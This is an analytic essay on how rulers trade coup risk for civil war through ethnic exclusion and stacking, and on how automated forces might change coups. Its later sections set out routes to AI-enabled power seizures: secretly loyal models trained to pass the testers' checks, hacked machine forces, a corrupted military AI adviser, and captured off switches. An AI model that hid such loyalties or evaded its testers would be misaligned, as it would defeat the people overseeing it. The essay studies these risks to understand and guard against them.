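Roessler (2011) argues in *The Enemy Within* that African rulers shut rival ethnic groups out of power, despite the risk of civil war, because sharing power would give those groups the means to stage a coup. He later called this dilemma the coup–civil war trap.

The trap arises where political institutions are weak, most wealth comes from controlling the government, and armed men follow powerful leaders from their own ethnic group. Roessler described the usual sequence in a 2013 article on South Sudan. A ruler allies with a rival leader, which brings support and information from the rival's group and helps prevent a rebellion. But the alliance also gives the rival posts, soldiers and access to the capital, and he cannot prove that he will never use them against the ruler. The ruler therefore takes precautions, such as giving the main security posts to his own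 group. The rival then suspects that the ruler is about to dismiss or kill him, and prepares to strike first. Eventually the ruler throws him out, and the rival goes home and raises an army.

Rulers accept this outcome because a rebellion is less likely than a coup to remove them. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) summarise Roessler's argument that coup plotters already control part of the state, whereas rebels have to build their own army.

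In an invented example, a ruler who shares power with a rival faces an 8 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of the attempts succeed. The yearly chance of a rebellion is 2 per cent, and one rebellion in ten topples the ruler. His yearly risk of falling is therefore 4.2 per cent, with 4 points from coups and 0.2 from rebellion. If he shuts the rival out and the success rates stay the same, the chance of a coup attempt drops to 2 per cent and the chance of a rebellion rises to 12 per cent. His risk of falling drops to 2.2 per cent, but the country's risk of civil war is six times as high.

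Roessler tested the argument with the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which lists the ethnic groups that hold power in each country, and added new data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions in Africa. He found that excluding a group lowered the risk of a coup but raised the risk of civil war. Rulers were especially likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power. In the first three years after such a purge, those allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the government. The ratio alone does not show how common these rebellions were.

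A ruler can also trade a lower risk of coups for a higher risk of civil war without favouring an ethnic group. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, studied 49 African states from 1970 to 2000, using the effective number of ground forces to measure how far each ruler had divided the military. The chance of a new civil conflict in a given year was 1.1 per cent with one force, 3.2 per cent with three and 5.9 per cent with four. Many of these conflicts were small, as the study counted those with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year. One likely reason for the increase is that rulers keep their best troops out of the fighting. According to Powell, Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, refused to send his well-trained presidential division into the war that ended his rule in 1997.

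### Congo after Mobutu

Mobutu's successor, Laurent Kabila, soon faced the same trap. Roessler's 2016 book *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* covers 35 countries and treats the war that began in Congo in 1998 as a typical case.

Kabila had overthrown Mobutu at the head of a coalition that depended on Rwanda, Uganda and Congolese Tutsi fighters. A Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, became chief of staff of the Congolese army. The people who had put Kabila in power were therefore well placed to remove him, and many Congolese resented their influence. In July 1998 he dismissed Kabarebe and ordered the Rwandan troops to leave. Within days, army units in the east rebelled with Rwandan support, and Kabarebe flew soldiers across the country to attack the capital, Kinshasa, from the west. Angolan and Zimbabwean troops saved the city, but the war continued until 2003.

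Hendrix concludes in a review of the book that such rulers would rather fight rebels in the countryside than risk a coup. Kabila's choice worked roughly as intended, since the rebels never took Kinshasa, but one of his own bodyguards shot him dead in January 2001.

South Sudan followed a similar course in 2013. President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, dismissed his vice-president, Riek Machar, a Nuer, and in December factions of the presidential guard began fighting each other. Machar fled and raised a rebellion among the Nuer. Roessler argued at the time that the ruling party could have settled their rivalry, but that Kiir feared losing a party vote and postponed its convention indefinitely. Machar returned to government under a 2018 peace agreement. By February 2026 that agreement was collapsing and violence had returned, according to Geeska's *South Sudan's quiet reversal* (2026).

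Researchers disagree about whether sharing power invites coups. *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, a study of 137 states from 1946 to 2013, found that bringing dangerous, internally divided groups into government reduced ethnic conflict and had a negligible effect on coups. Its results may differ from Roessler's partly because he studied only Africa. Paine (2020), in *The Dictator’s Power‐Sharing Dilemma*, argues that rulers can include rivals more safely if they control officers' promotions or have institutions that make coups difficult. Angola's first government, which had neither, excluded its rivals at independence and fought a civil war for decades.

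### The danger of building or dismantling an ethnic army

Ethnic stacking can cause the coups it is meant to prevent. Harkness (2016), in *The ethnic army and the state*, noted that early studies had found little consistent link between ethnicity and coups. Later results suggest that a country's ethnic mix matters less than what its rulers do with the army. Harkness (2018), in *Statistical Tests*, found that African countries where rulers built ethnic armies after independence, despite having a diverse officer corps, had nearly four times as many coup attempts as others. Officers from excluded groups could see their careers ending while they still commanded troops.

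Dismantling an ethnic army was also dangerous. When elections brought in a leader from outside the group that dominated the army, the likelihood of a coup rose from under 25 per cent to 66 per cent. Kenya's only coup attempt, in 1982, followed a change of president rather than a democratic transition. The new president, Daniel arap Moi, had begun to break up the army his predecessor had stacked, starting with the high command. Harkness's *When Soldiers Rebel* describes how Luo and Kikuyu junior officers seized Nairobi's airport and the national radio station before loyal units defeated them.

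African leaders who ethnically stacked their security forces stayed in office longer on average, according to the University of St Andrews' *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (2021), which reports on a dataset Harkness and colleagues compiled covering decolonisation to 2018. About a third of the leaders had done so.

| How the leader used stacking | Average time in office |
|---|---|
| No stacking | 71.5 months |
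| Regular military only | 111.2 months |
| Paramilitary units of co-ethnics under the leader's personal control | 147.7 months |

Leaders who favoured their own ethnic group only in the highest ranks ruled for 132.1 months on average, compared with 97 months for those who also favoured it among ordinary soldiers.

These averages exaggerate the benefit. Leaders of established democracies almost never stack their armies, and many leave office after losing elections or reaching term limits. Rulers who last longer also have more time to stack. The two sets of findings are still compatible, because an ethnic army may be dangerous to build but useful once it exists, like the new rival forces that De Bruin studied.

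### Why kinship protects a ruler

Soldiers from the ruler's ethnic group often have a personal stake in the ruler's survival. Harkness writes that stacking works partly by "binding soldiers to the fate of their leader", as quoted in ADF's *Scholars Look to Ethnicity to Understand Niger Coup* (2023). If the group has held the best posts for years, its members may expect revenge when the ruler falls. Like the guards in De Bruin's cases, they then have their own reasons to fight a coup.

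Kinship also makes plots harder to hide, because relatives, neighbours and religious leaders know the soldiers. These people can also put pressure on soldiers, as Alawite religious leaders did when Rifaat al-Asad challenged his brother in 1984. But family ties had also helped Rifaat become a threat.

Stacking provides local knowledge only about the ruler's own group. To learn about other regions, a ruler needs allies who live there, and excluding their groups drives them away. Roessler traces this process in Darfur, in western Sudan. The government put down a rebellion there in the early 1990s with the help of local allies. It lost many of them when President Omar al-Bashir broke with the Islamist leader Hassan al-Turabi at the end of that decade, and a much larger rebellion began in 2003.

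### Guards without local ties

Rulers have used enforcers from outside local society before, by hiring foreigners. On 10 August 1792, a crowd and armed volunteers attacked the Tuileries palace in Paris, where Louis XVI lived. Most of the French National Guardsmen on duty joined the attackers. About 900 Swiss Guards, foreign professionals serving the king, stayed and fought, although he had already left. He then ordered them to stop firing. Around 600 died, many after surrendering, and the legislature suspended the king the same day. The Swiss did not share the crowd's politics, which made them more reliable than the French troops, but they were too few to save the monarchy.

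In the Comoros, an island state off East Africa, the foreign guards became a threat to the president. Bob Denard, a French mercenary, overthrew the government in 1978 with about fifty men and restored a former president, Ahmed Abdallah. Denard then ran Abdallah's Presidential Guard, in which European officers commanded several hundred local soldiers. By late 1989 Abdallah had reportedly agreed to replace him. That November someone shot Abdallah dead in his palace while Denard was in the room. Denard's men took control of the country but left within three weeks, when French troops arrived. Denard denied responsibility for the killing, and a French court acquitted him of murder in 1999.

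Denard needed local support to govern, though not to seize a palace. This need gives rulers some protection against foreign guards, and may be one reason Niger's junta was willing to rely on Russian troops in 2026. But mixing foreigners with kin does not guarantee safety. Idi Amin filled Uganda's army with members of his own Kakua group, Nubians and rebels from southern Sudan, yet Harkness counts at least seven coup attempts against him.

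Like foreign guards, a machine force has no family in the crowd and no reason to sympathise with it, but unlike them, it has no interests of its own. Denard's men followed Denard, whereas automated weapons would act for whoever controlled the software, who could be a local politician or general able to govern afterwards.

| | Kin | Foreign guards | Machine force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to protect the ruler | Their own position, and perhaps their lives | Pay and contracts | None; it follows whoever controls the software |
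| Warning of plots | Relatives and neighbours may talk | Little contact with local plotters | Records of commands, if loyal people check them |
| Knowledge of rival regions | Poor | Poor | Camera and phone data, but few local sources |

Machines might collect a great deal of information about rival regions by following trucks with drones and searching phone records, but knowing whether a driver is a rebel or a trader often depends on a local person who is willing to say. Roessler expected Kiir's forces to use indiscriminate violence in Nuer areas because they lacked this local help, and an automated force with poor information could do the same on a larger scale.

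### Would a ruler still share power?

Automation could remove one of the main reasons to share power. Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that power sharing depends on the balance of threats, so a ruler includes a rival group when that group could otherwise fight its way back to the capital. An automated force that could reliably stop a rebel column would make that threat less credible. In the invented example above, if one rebellion in fifty succeeded instead of one in ten, a ruler who excluded the rival would face a yearly risk of losing power of 1.24 per cent instead of 2.2 per cent. The country's risk of civil war would still be 12 per cent.

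Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Sharing power makes the opposition stronger, so a ruler may prefer to fight a revolt now rather than bargain later from a weaker position. A loyal machine force would strengthen the ruler's position further. But excluded groups might still rebel, because they could hold territory far from the capital or buy their own drones.

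Automation could instead make it safer to include rivals. A defence minister from another ethnic group is dangerous to the ruler because soldiers obey the ministry. If the ministry could not command the automated force alone, the ruler could appoint the minister with less fear of a coup. This follows Paine's point that rulers who are better protected against coups can include rivals more safely.

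The rival might still reject such an offer. Meng and colleagues distinguish sharing power from sharing only money and jobs. A ruler can take back a job at any time unless its holder can retaliate. Removing the rival's soldiers makes the ruler safer but makes the ruler's promises less believable. A rival who expects to lose the post within a year may rebel at once.

Shared control of the software might reduce this problem. If the force could operate only with both groups' approval, the rival could stop the ruler from using it against the rival's group but could not use it alone for a coup. A rival with his own troops can both protect his group and attempt a coup. But under shared control, the rival could still withhold approval while his supporters marched on the capital.

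### Stacking the control room

Rulers who no longer needed members of their own ethnic group in the ranks might still want them in the offices that hold the cryptographic keys and approve updates. That might take dozens of people instead of the thousands an ethnic army requires. This would resemble the light stacking that was associated with longer rule in Harkness's data. But a small ethnic group might not have enough skilled engineers, just as Saddam Hussein's home town could not supply enough men for the Republican Guard.

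Concentrating control in one group could also make a democratic transition harder. A newly elected president from another group might find that engineers loyal to the previous president held the keys. Dismissing them could provoke the kind of resistance that Harkness found when leaders inherited an ethnic army, and a few engineers might be enough to disable the force.

### What would count as evidence

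No ruler has yet replaced an ethnic guard with an automated force, so there is no direct evidence. If automation encourages exclusion, we would expect rulers who adopt it to drop rival groups from government even when those groups have not become weaker. If stacking moves to the people who control the machines, we would expect the ruler's group to hold a smaller share of posts in guard units and a larger share in the offices that manage the machines' keys and updates. Researchers could check the first prediction with the Ethnic Power Relations data. The second would be harder to check, because governments seldom publish the names of people in such offices.

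Armed drones that Turkey has sold to several African governments could provide an earlier but weaker test of whether ethnic stacking still matters. People still fly them, but a few pilots can attack rebels in areas where the government has little support on the ground.

Simple comparisons would mislead in either case. According to *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, governments decide whether to share power partly based on how threatening a rival is. Governments that face rebels are also more likely to buy drones, so exclusion, war and automation could appear together even if automation caused neither of the others. A better test would be a sudden loss of the technology, such as when a foreign supplier stops its updates for reasons unrelated to how the ruler treats other groups. If the ruler then brought rivals back into government or recruited more kin into the guard, automation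 had probably been reducing the need to do so.

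## How could automated forces make it easier to seize power?

Automated forces could make it easier to seize power because a plotter who controlled the machines would not have to recruit the soldiers they replaced. A smaller plot is easier to keep secret, and it would not be slowed by soldiers waiting to see which side is winning. The argument applies fully only to forces far more automated than today's, although a plotter might need to control only part of a force.

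Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. They note that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of them can refuse. They argue that a leader could do without these people by using AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

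These seizures of power include self-coups, which are takeovers by heads of state, and takeovers by executives of AI companies. An executive's takeover would not count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, because a company is outside the state.

### Four routes to control

| Route | Who might use it | Who must knowingly join the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Command structure that favours one person | Head of state or senior commander | Possibly nobody else |
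| Secret loyalty | Most likely an AI company executive | A few developers, or nobody if AI does their work |
| Hacking | Anyone with much better hacking tools than the defenders | A small team at most |
| Secretly built force | Head of state, senior officer or company executive | Many people today, few if AI runs the research and the factories |

An AI system with a singular loyalty openly puts one person's or group's orders first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Many people would have to approve the purchase, but they would be approving a defence policy rather than a coup. If he later gave the robots an illegal order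 to seize power, he might not need anyone else's help.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says a president could defend building robots that don't check whether their orders are legal by saying that drones never have. If the robots did check, the president would need a legal excuse that they accepted. With a copy of the model, he could try thousands of excuses in private, whereas a human general who heard a bad one might report it.

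A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the official commanders. Creating one in a leading model today would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. Davidson thinks the ideal group would include both the staff who shape a model's behaviour and the staff who test it for hidden aims. The staff who shape it might be able to do it alone if they could read the testers' code and train the model to pass their tests. If AI systems did the company's research, an executive might be able to order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, without any human help. That model could then pass the loyalty on to later ones, including those that design weapons.

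Building a secret loyalty into an army's AI systems would be hard. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought concedes that such deception is still basic and easy to discover. Davidson also expects an army to use hundreds of specialised AI systems in different machines. The loyalty would have to spread to enough of them without alerting contractors and military reviewers, who already look for foreign sabotage. He does not know whether that would be possible.

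Hackers would not need anyone in the army to cooperate, but they would have to break into many machines at once. That might be possible if a few people had much better hacking tools than everyone else, or if one company's AI had designed most of the machines with the same flaws. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of a force, whereas other attacks only disable it.

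Events in 2026 made part of this argument more concrete. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, to its own staff, some customers and organisations using it for defence. This kept the model from most attackers but left a few people with an ability that others lacked, the situation Davidson and his colleagues had warned about. In October, Biddle (2026) described documents in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* showing that the US military was trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries. Both cases suggest that hacking will need fewer people, though neither shows that anyone could take over an army this way.

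A secretly built force is the only route to seizing power that does not require the army to automate first. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that an insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. They mistakenly halve the volume of each drone, but at the correct size eight billion would still fit, nearly filling the hangar. Plotters would need only enough for a capital city, and a million drones would take up about 32 cubic metres, roughly what a small shipping container holds.

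Storing the drones is easier than making them. Someone has to design, build, arm and test them, and nobody is known to have an insect-sized weapon of this kind. Larger drones are already cheap. Radio Free Asia's *Despots face a security rethink in the age of drones* puts the cost of a long-range armed drone for Myanmar's rebels at about $1,500, so a thousand would cost $1.5 million. Plotters could raise that much, but they would still need builders and pilots who kept quiet. Doing without those people would take automated factories as well as automated weapons, which makes this the most speculative of the four routes.

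### The arithmetic of secrecy

If each conspirator independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plot before it begins, a plot with *n* members stays secret with probability 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Conspirators | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 150 | 5% |

Reducing the number of people in a plot from 100 to five makes it about seven times as likely to stay secret. Even reducing it to 50 nearly triples the chance, so a plotter would gain a lot from machines that replaced only some of the people.

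The model leaves out time. If the 2 per cent is a monthly risk, five people keeping a secret for twenty months are as likely to be exposed as 100 people keeping it for one. This matters most for secret loyalties, because years could pass between training an AI model and using it in weapons. Davidson told Filan that someone might test a stored copy of a model with a new method five years later and find the loyalty.

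It also leaves out evidence that does not come from people. Tampering with software can leave traces in training data, code and records of who changed what. If an audit has a 50 per cent chance of finding them, the five-person plot stays secret 45 per cent of the time, about as often as a 39-person plot that leaves no traces.

The table also leaves out people who refuse to join. If a colonel approaches ten colleagues and recruits eight, the two who refuse know about the plot, and they may be the most likely to report him. Counting them would make large plots look even riskier. But real plotters choose people they trust and often tell ordinary soldiers nothing until the last moment, so a coup that uses 100 soldiers may have had only ten conspirators. The table therefore probably overstates how much machines would help a plotter who would otherwise recruit this carefully.

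The number of people involved matters least when a head of state openly demands obedient machines. Davidson notes that such a leader claims a legitimate reason for each step, so there is little to expose. The leader might tell no one of an intention to misuse the machines, or might form it only later.

### Machines that do not wait to see who is winning

In Singh's account, commanders watch one another before they choose a side, and a plot can fail if too many of them hesitate or refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of the Soviet coup planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, who were supposed to lead the assault, refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

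If software shared by many machines accepted an order to storm a parliament, every machine that received the order would carry it out without checking whether the others were joining. The plotter would not need to seize a radio station to convince them. Shared software could also work against plotters, since machines that reliably rejected illegal orders would all reject them, even after a false broadcast. The decision that hundreds of officers now make separately during a coup would depend largely on what a few people had built into the software beforehand.

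A plotter might not need the whole force, because small groups can win when no one else intervenes. Forethought's examples include 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. A third example, in which about 150 soldiers overthrew Gabon's president in 1964, is weaker. French troops restored him within two days, so the coup failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule.

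Davidson told Filan that a plotter could succeed if 10 per cent of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In McMahon and Slantchev's formula for a fight, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. By this formula, the plotter would win one time in ten if the other 90 per cent all resisted, half the time if only 10 per cent of the force resisted, and five times in six if 2 per cent did.

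Plotters can therefore gain as much by stopping loyal units as by capturing more machines. Stopping them may be easier, because an attacker who cannot make a drone obey might still disable it by corrupting its software or keys. Plotters could also mislead human officers. In another of the scenarios, senior officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and it tells all its users at once that the coup has broad support. This would require an army that relied heavily on one source of advice, but it would not require autonomous weapons.

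### Armies will be mostly human for years

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, makes the best recent case for doubting this danger. Steckler, a former US Army company commander, is writing about AI that seizes power for itself, but human plotters would face most of the same obstacles. The US military has more than two million troops, and its equipment is generally guarded, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler was once responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons, and thinks that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. People still have to switch on small drones and load larger ones onto catapults.

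Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. In TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026), the former chief expects only "the beginning of autonomous systems of autonomous systems" by 2030.

Davidson and his colleagues reply that military competition will speed up deployment and that plotters need only part of an army. There is some support for the first reply. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy that, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, aims for an "AI-first" military. But announcing such a goal is much easier than replacing thousands of aircraft, ships and tanks.

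The second reply is stronger. A palace guard is much smaller than an army, so a ruler could automate it sooner, and it is already near the places that plotters must seize. The plotters themselves could also be the people Steckler says machines still need. If 20 people with drones could do the work of 100 soldiers, the plot's chance of staying secret in the simple model would rise from 13 to 67 per cent.

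Human approval may also protect less than it seems to. According to Vision of Humanity's reporting on the 2026 Global Peace Index, AI has cut the time needed to review and authorise a strike in several recent conflicts from about a day to about 20 seconds. Someone who approves strikes that quickly might not notice that a target is a loyal unit's barracks, so a plotter might not have to recruit that person.

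Steckler and Davidson disagree partly about how to combine the odds. Steckler argues that many separate obstacles make a takeover improbable, even if a powerful AI could overcome any one of them. Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up", and explained it as roughly two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each. Multiplying those chances gives 16 per cent, whereas five such steps would give 1 per cent, but this assumes that the steps are independent. If one breakthrough in AI improved hacking, weapons design and planning together, as Davidson and his colleagues expect, a plotter who completed one step would be more likely to complete the others. Factories, training and procurement would not necessarily speed up as much, which supports Steckler's view for the next few years.

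### Can plotters keep control of the machines?

Automated forces need people to charge, rearm and repair them, and those people could refuse to work for a new government. Forethought responds that AI workers could replace strikers. That might be true in a society with millions of capable robots, but a plotter who seized power before then would still depend on human crews. Even so, a strike may not stop the coup, since many coups succeed or fail within a day. A force already fuelled and armed could take a palace before a strike had much effect, though small battery-powered drones would need people again within hours.

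Loyal officers might also jam the machines or switch them off. Davidson and his colleagues recommend a remote off switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. It would help only if someone other than the plotter held it and the signal could reach the machines, so jamming could backfire by blocking that signal. A head of state attempting a self-coup might control the switch legally, and a hacker might disable it before it could be used. A plotter who gained control of the switch could also shut down the loyal machines.

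The machines might also fail to obey the plotter. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI agents lack loyalty and honour, that attempts to motivate them are futile, and that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. This claim is too strong, since a machine can follow orders without honour. But a plotter cannot rehearse a coup in the real capital, and software that usually obeys might fail during the coup itself.

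Filan suggested that fear of an AI's hidden aims might deter company executives from using it to seize power. An executive who was 95 per cent sure that a secretly loyal AI had no aims of its own would still face a 5 per cent chance of handing power to the AI. Davidson was not convinced, because a company that had already released the model widely would have accepted much of that risk. But he agreed that an executive who worried about it would be slower to put the company's AI into the military, which would make a coup harder.

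### Holding a capital is not governing a country

A new government also needs officials, workers and businesses to cooperate. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic government. He expects sufficiently powerful AI to weaken this check by replacing people who refuse to cooperate. This is the least convincing of the replies, at least for an early attempt. A small automated force could be able to storm a few buildings many years before AI and robots are widespread enough across the economy to run hospitals, ports, courts and tax offices without their staff.

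Armed resistance may also be harder to suppress than it once was. Myanmar's army seized power in 2021 and was still fighting a civil war four years later. David Hutt argues in a Radio Free Asia article that no state can monopolise drones, and that the junta would probably have won much sooner if the rebels had not had them. Autonomous weapons might do better against such rebels than Myanmar's soldiers, but they would have to find them first, often in places where local people would not help.

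With automated forces, five plotters might take power more easily than 100 but find it harder to keep. A general who has persuaded 100 officers begins with allies who can command garrisons and run ministries. Five plotters with a captured drone force would have to find such allies afterwards, and everyone they approached would know how few they were.

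## Would automated forces protect rulers better than human ones?

If the ruler kept control of the software, an automated force would probably prevent most coups by officers. But it would also protect a ruler who broke the law, because machines would not refuse orders to fire on a crowd or clear a parliament unless someone had designed them to refuse. Some legal scholars want governments to require that design, but tests suggest that AI models do not yet refuse reliably enough for the requirement to work.

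### How automation blocks an officers' coup

Machines under the ruler's control would make each step of a classic coup harder. Such a coup begins with an officer's grievance. The officer then sounds out colleagues, moves troops to the capital's key buildings and tries to convince everyone else that resistance is pointless.

| Step | With human soldiers | With machines the ruler controls |
|---|---|---|
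| Grievance | Missed promotions, low pay or a badly run war | Machines have no careers or pay |
| Recruitment | Private talks with trusted colleagues | Only the people who run the machines are worth recruiting |
| Movement | A commander can invent a reason to move troops | Every order leaves a record |
| Persuasion | Other commanders hear a broadcast and join the likely winner | Machines follow authorised orders, whatever the television announces |
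| Fighting | The ruler needs units willing to resist | The ruler can halt captured machines from the centre |

Missed promotions and shared complaints took Colonel Ma'aji, the alleged leader of the Nigerian plot, through the first two steps. He could not have recruited drones this way. Automation would also leave the ruler with fewer people to watch, although a plot among them would be harder to detect because fewer people could reveal it.

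Records of orders to automated forces could give a ruler earlier warning of a coup. The 2026 mutiny in Niamey became obvious when the shooting started, but an unexpected order for automated vehicles to leave their base would appear in the records at once. That helps only if someone loyal is monitoring the records, even at one in the morning, and the plotters cannot alter them. A central command to halt the machines could also spare the ruler a battle like the one Benin's government fought for its broadcaster in 2025. But the ruler would have to know which machines the plotters had captured, because halting every machine would leave the palace unguarded.

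In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect these advantages to attract governments. They write that AI systems, if successfully controlled, "do not form independent power bases" or challenge authority out of personal conviction.

The argument depends mostly on that condition. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general with an army of strength 8 stayed loyal only if the outside threat was at least about 31. If automation let the ruler build a force of strength 20, the same formula would apply to anyone who could turn it against the ruler, and that person would stay loyal only if the threat was at least about 90. So the ruler would have fewer potential traitors, but each would be more dangerous.

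Replacing officers with machines could also provoke an early coup, as De Bruin found with new rival forces.

### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers are dangerous to a ruler because they can decide whether to obey. The same freedom has limited what rulers can do to the public. In Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack the parliament, and some of the tank crews sent there joined its defenders.

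Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fled on 14 January 2011 after weeks of protest. He had kept the army small and relied on a much larger police force, so army officers had little to lose when he fell. Early reports said the army's commander had refused an order to shoot protesters. Later accounts cast doubt on whether anyone gave that order, but the army did not try to save Ben Ali.

Egypt's army refused to shoot protesters for one ruler, but it did not go on to defend democracy. It announced on 31 January 2011 that it would not use force against protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned eleven days later. The generals then took power. In July 2013 they overthrew Mubarak's elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, and in August the security forces killed at least 817 people at one Cairo sit-in, by Human Rights Watch's count.

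Zoltan Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) compares uprisings ranging from Iran's in 1979 to the Arab revolts of 2011. Barany concludes that a regime can rarely survive a mass uprising without the army's support. That support depends, among other things, on how united the army is, how well the ruler has treated it, whether the soldiers are conscripts, and how large and varied the crowds are. Conscripts may have relatives among the protesters, while officers from a favoured ethnic group may fear what follows if the protesters win.

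Statistical studies also find that the army's choice matters when rulers face mass protests. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) examined forty nonviolent mass protests against authoritarian governments. The military repressed the protesters in nearly half of them and staged a coup in only six. Its second most common response was to shift its loyalty to the opposition. Such shifts were strongly associated with the dictator's departure and eventual democracy, while coups generally produced a new dictator.

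Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) estimated that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. The true effect is probably much smaller, because soldiers also desert rulers who are already losing. Even so, a ruler whose forces could not defect would be much harder to remove by protest.

### A force that nobody has to keep content

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have to care about their security forces because those forces are made up of people. A government that mistreats its soldiers, or the communities they come from, risks a coup. Its soldiers may also stand aside while others overthrow it, or refuse particular orders, individually or as a unit. Automation would weaken all these limits on governments, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew.

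A government with automated security forces has been compared to a state that lives on oil revenue. An oil state needs little tax from its citizens, so it can ignore them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Political scientists still dispute how much oil harms democracy, so the comparison makes the argument plausible but doesn't prove it.

Keeping a few hundred engineers and operators content would cost a ruler far less than keeping an army content. The ruler would also have little reason to care about the villages and suburbs that used to supply the soldiers.

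### Safer rulers and weaker constitutions

Automation under the ruler's control would have three effects on power.

| Effect | Human check that disappears | Result for the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer officers' coups | Officers' ability to remove the ruler | Better protected, if the ruler obeys the law |
| Easier self-coups | Refusal to enforce the ruler's illegal orders | Less protected |
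| Weaker uprisings | Refusal to fire on crowds | Harder to restore once the ruler has broken it |

All three make the ruler safer, but only the first helps the constitution. In an invented example, officers overthrow an elected president in 2 per cent of years, and a president carries out a successful self-coup in 1 per cent. Automation cuts the rate of officer coups to 0.5 per cent and raises the rate of self-coups to 3 per cent. Officers are then a quarter as likely to overthrow the president, but the yearly risk that someone overturns the constitution rises from about 3 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

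Human refusal helped stop a self-coup in South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Officers later testified that they had been ordered to drag the lawmakers out and had not done so. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who did their duties passively. A robot unit would have carried out an order to clear the chamber without such reluctance.

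Refusal by human soldiers is an unreliable check on rulers, although even hesitation can give opponents time to act. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament by a decree that the Constitutional Court found unconstitutional. Armed supporters of parliament then attacked Moscow's city hall and television centre. The army hesitated, and by Yeltsin's account the defence minister asked him to put the order in writing, but on 4 October tanks shelled the parliament building, which Alpha had refused to storm two years earlier.

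### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Designers could try to build the check back in. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in sensitive government jobs should refuse illegal orders. Such an agent would serve its superiors only within the law, unlike what the paper calls an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its superior into trouble.

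In one fictional scenario set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to kill an election rival. The agents steer the rival's self-driving bus off a bridge and make the attack look foreign. American soldiers would have a duty to disobey that order, and they might also fear prison. An AI agent has no such fear unless someone designs it to act as if it did. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants disputed that legal liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

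In earlier proposals, programmers would translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead expect agents to read the law itself. An agent would find the relevant rules, compare the order with them, consult a human lawyer in hard cases, and refuse if the action was too likely to be illegal.

In an armed force, this check would probably have to run in the command system, because small drones cannot run models that reason well and quickly. Anyone who could send orders directly to the drones would bypass it. A plotter could also split an illegal operation into steps that each look harmless, such as closing a road, moving some vehicles and cutting phone service for an hour.

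### Who decides what is legal?

An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach conclusions that no court would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider having it predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance that judges could be bribed or the president could issue a pardon. But many legal limits on a government never come before a court. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and it is unclear whether Congress could require military software to reject them. It would also be unsafe to let one judge change the behaviour of every government agent with a single ruling, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

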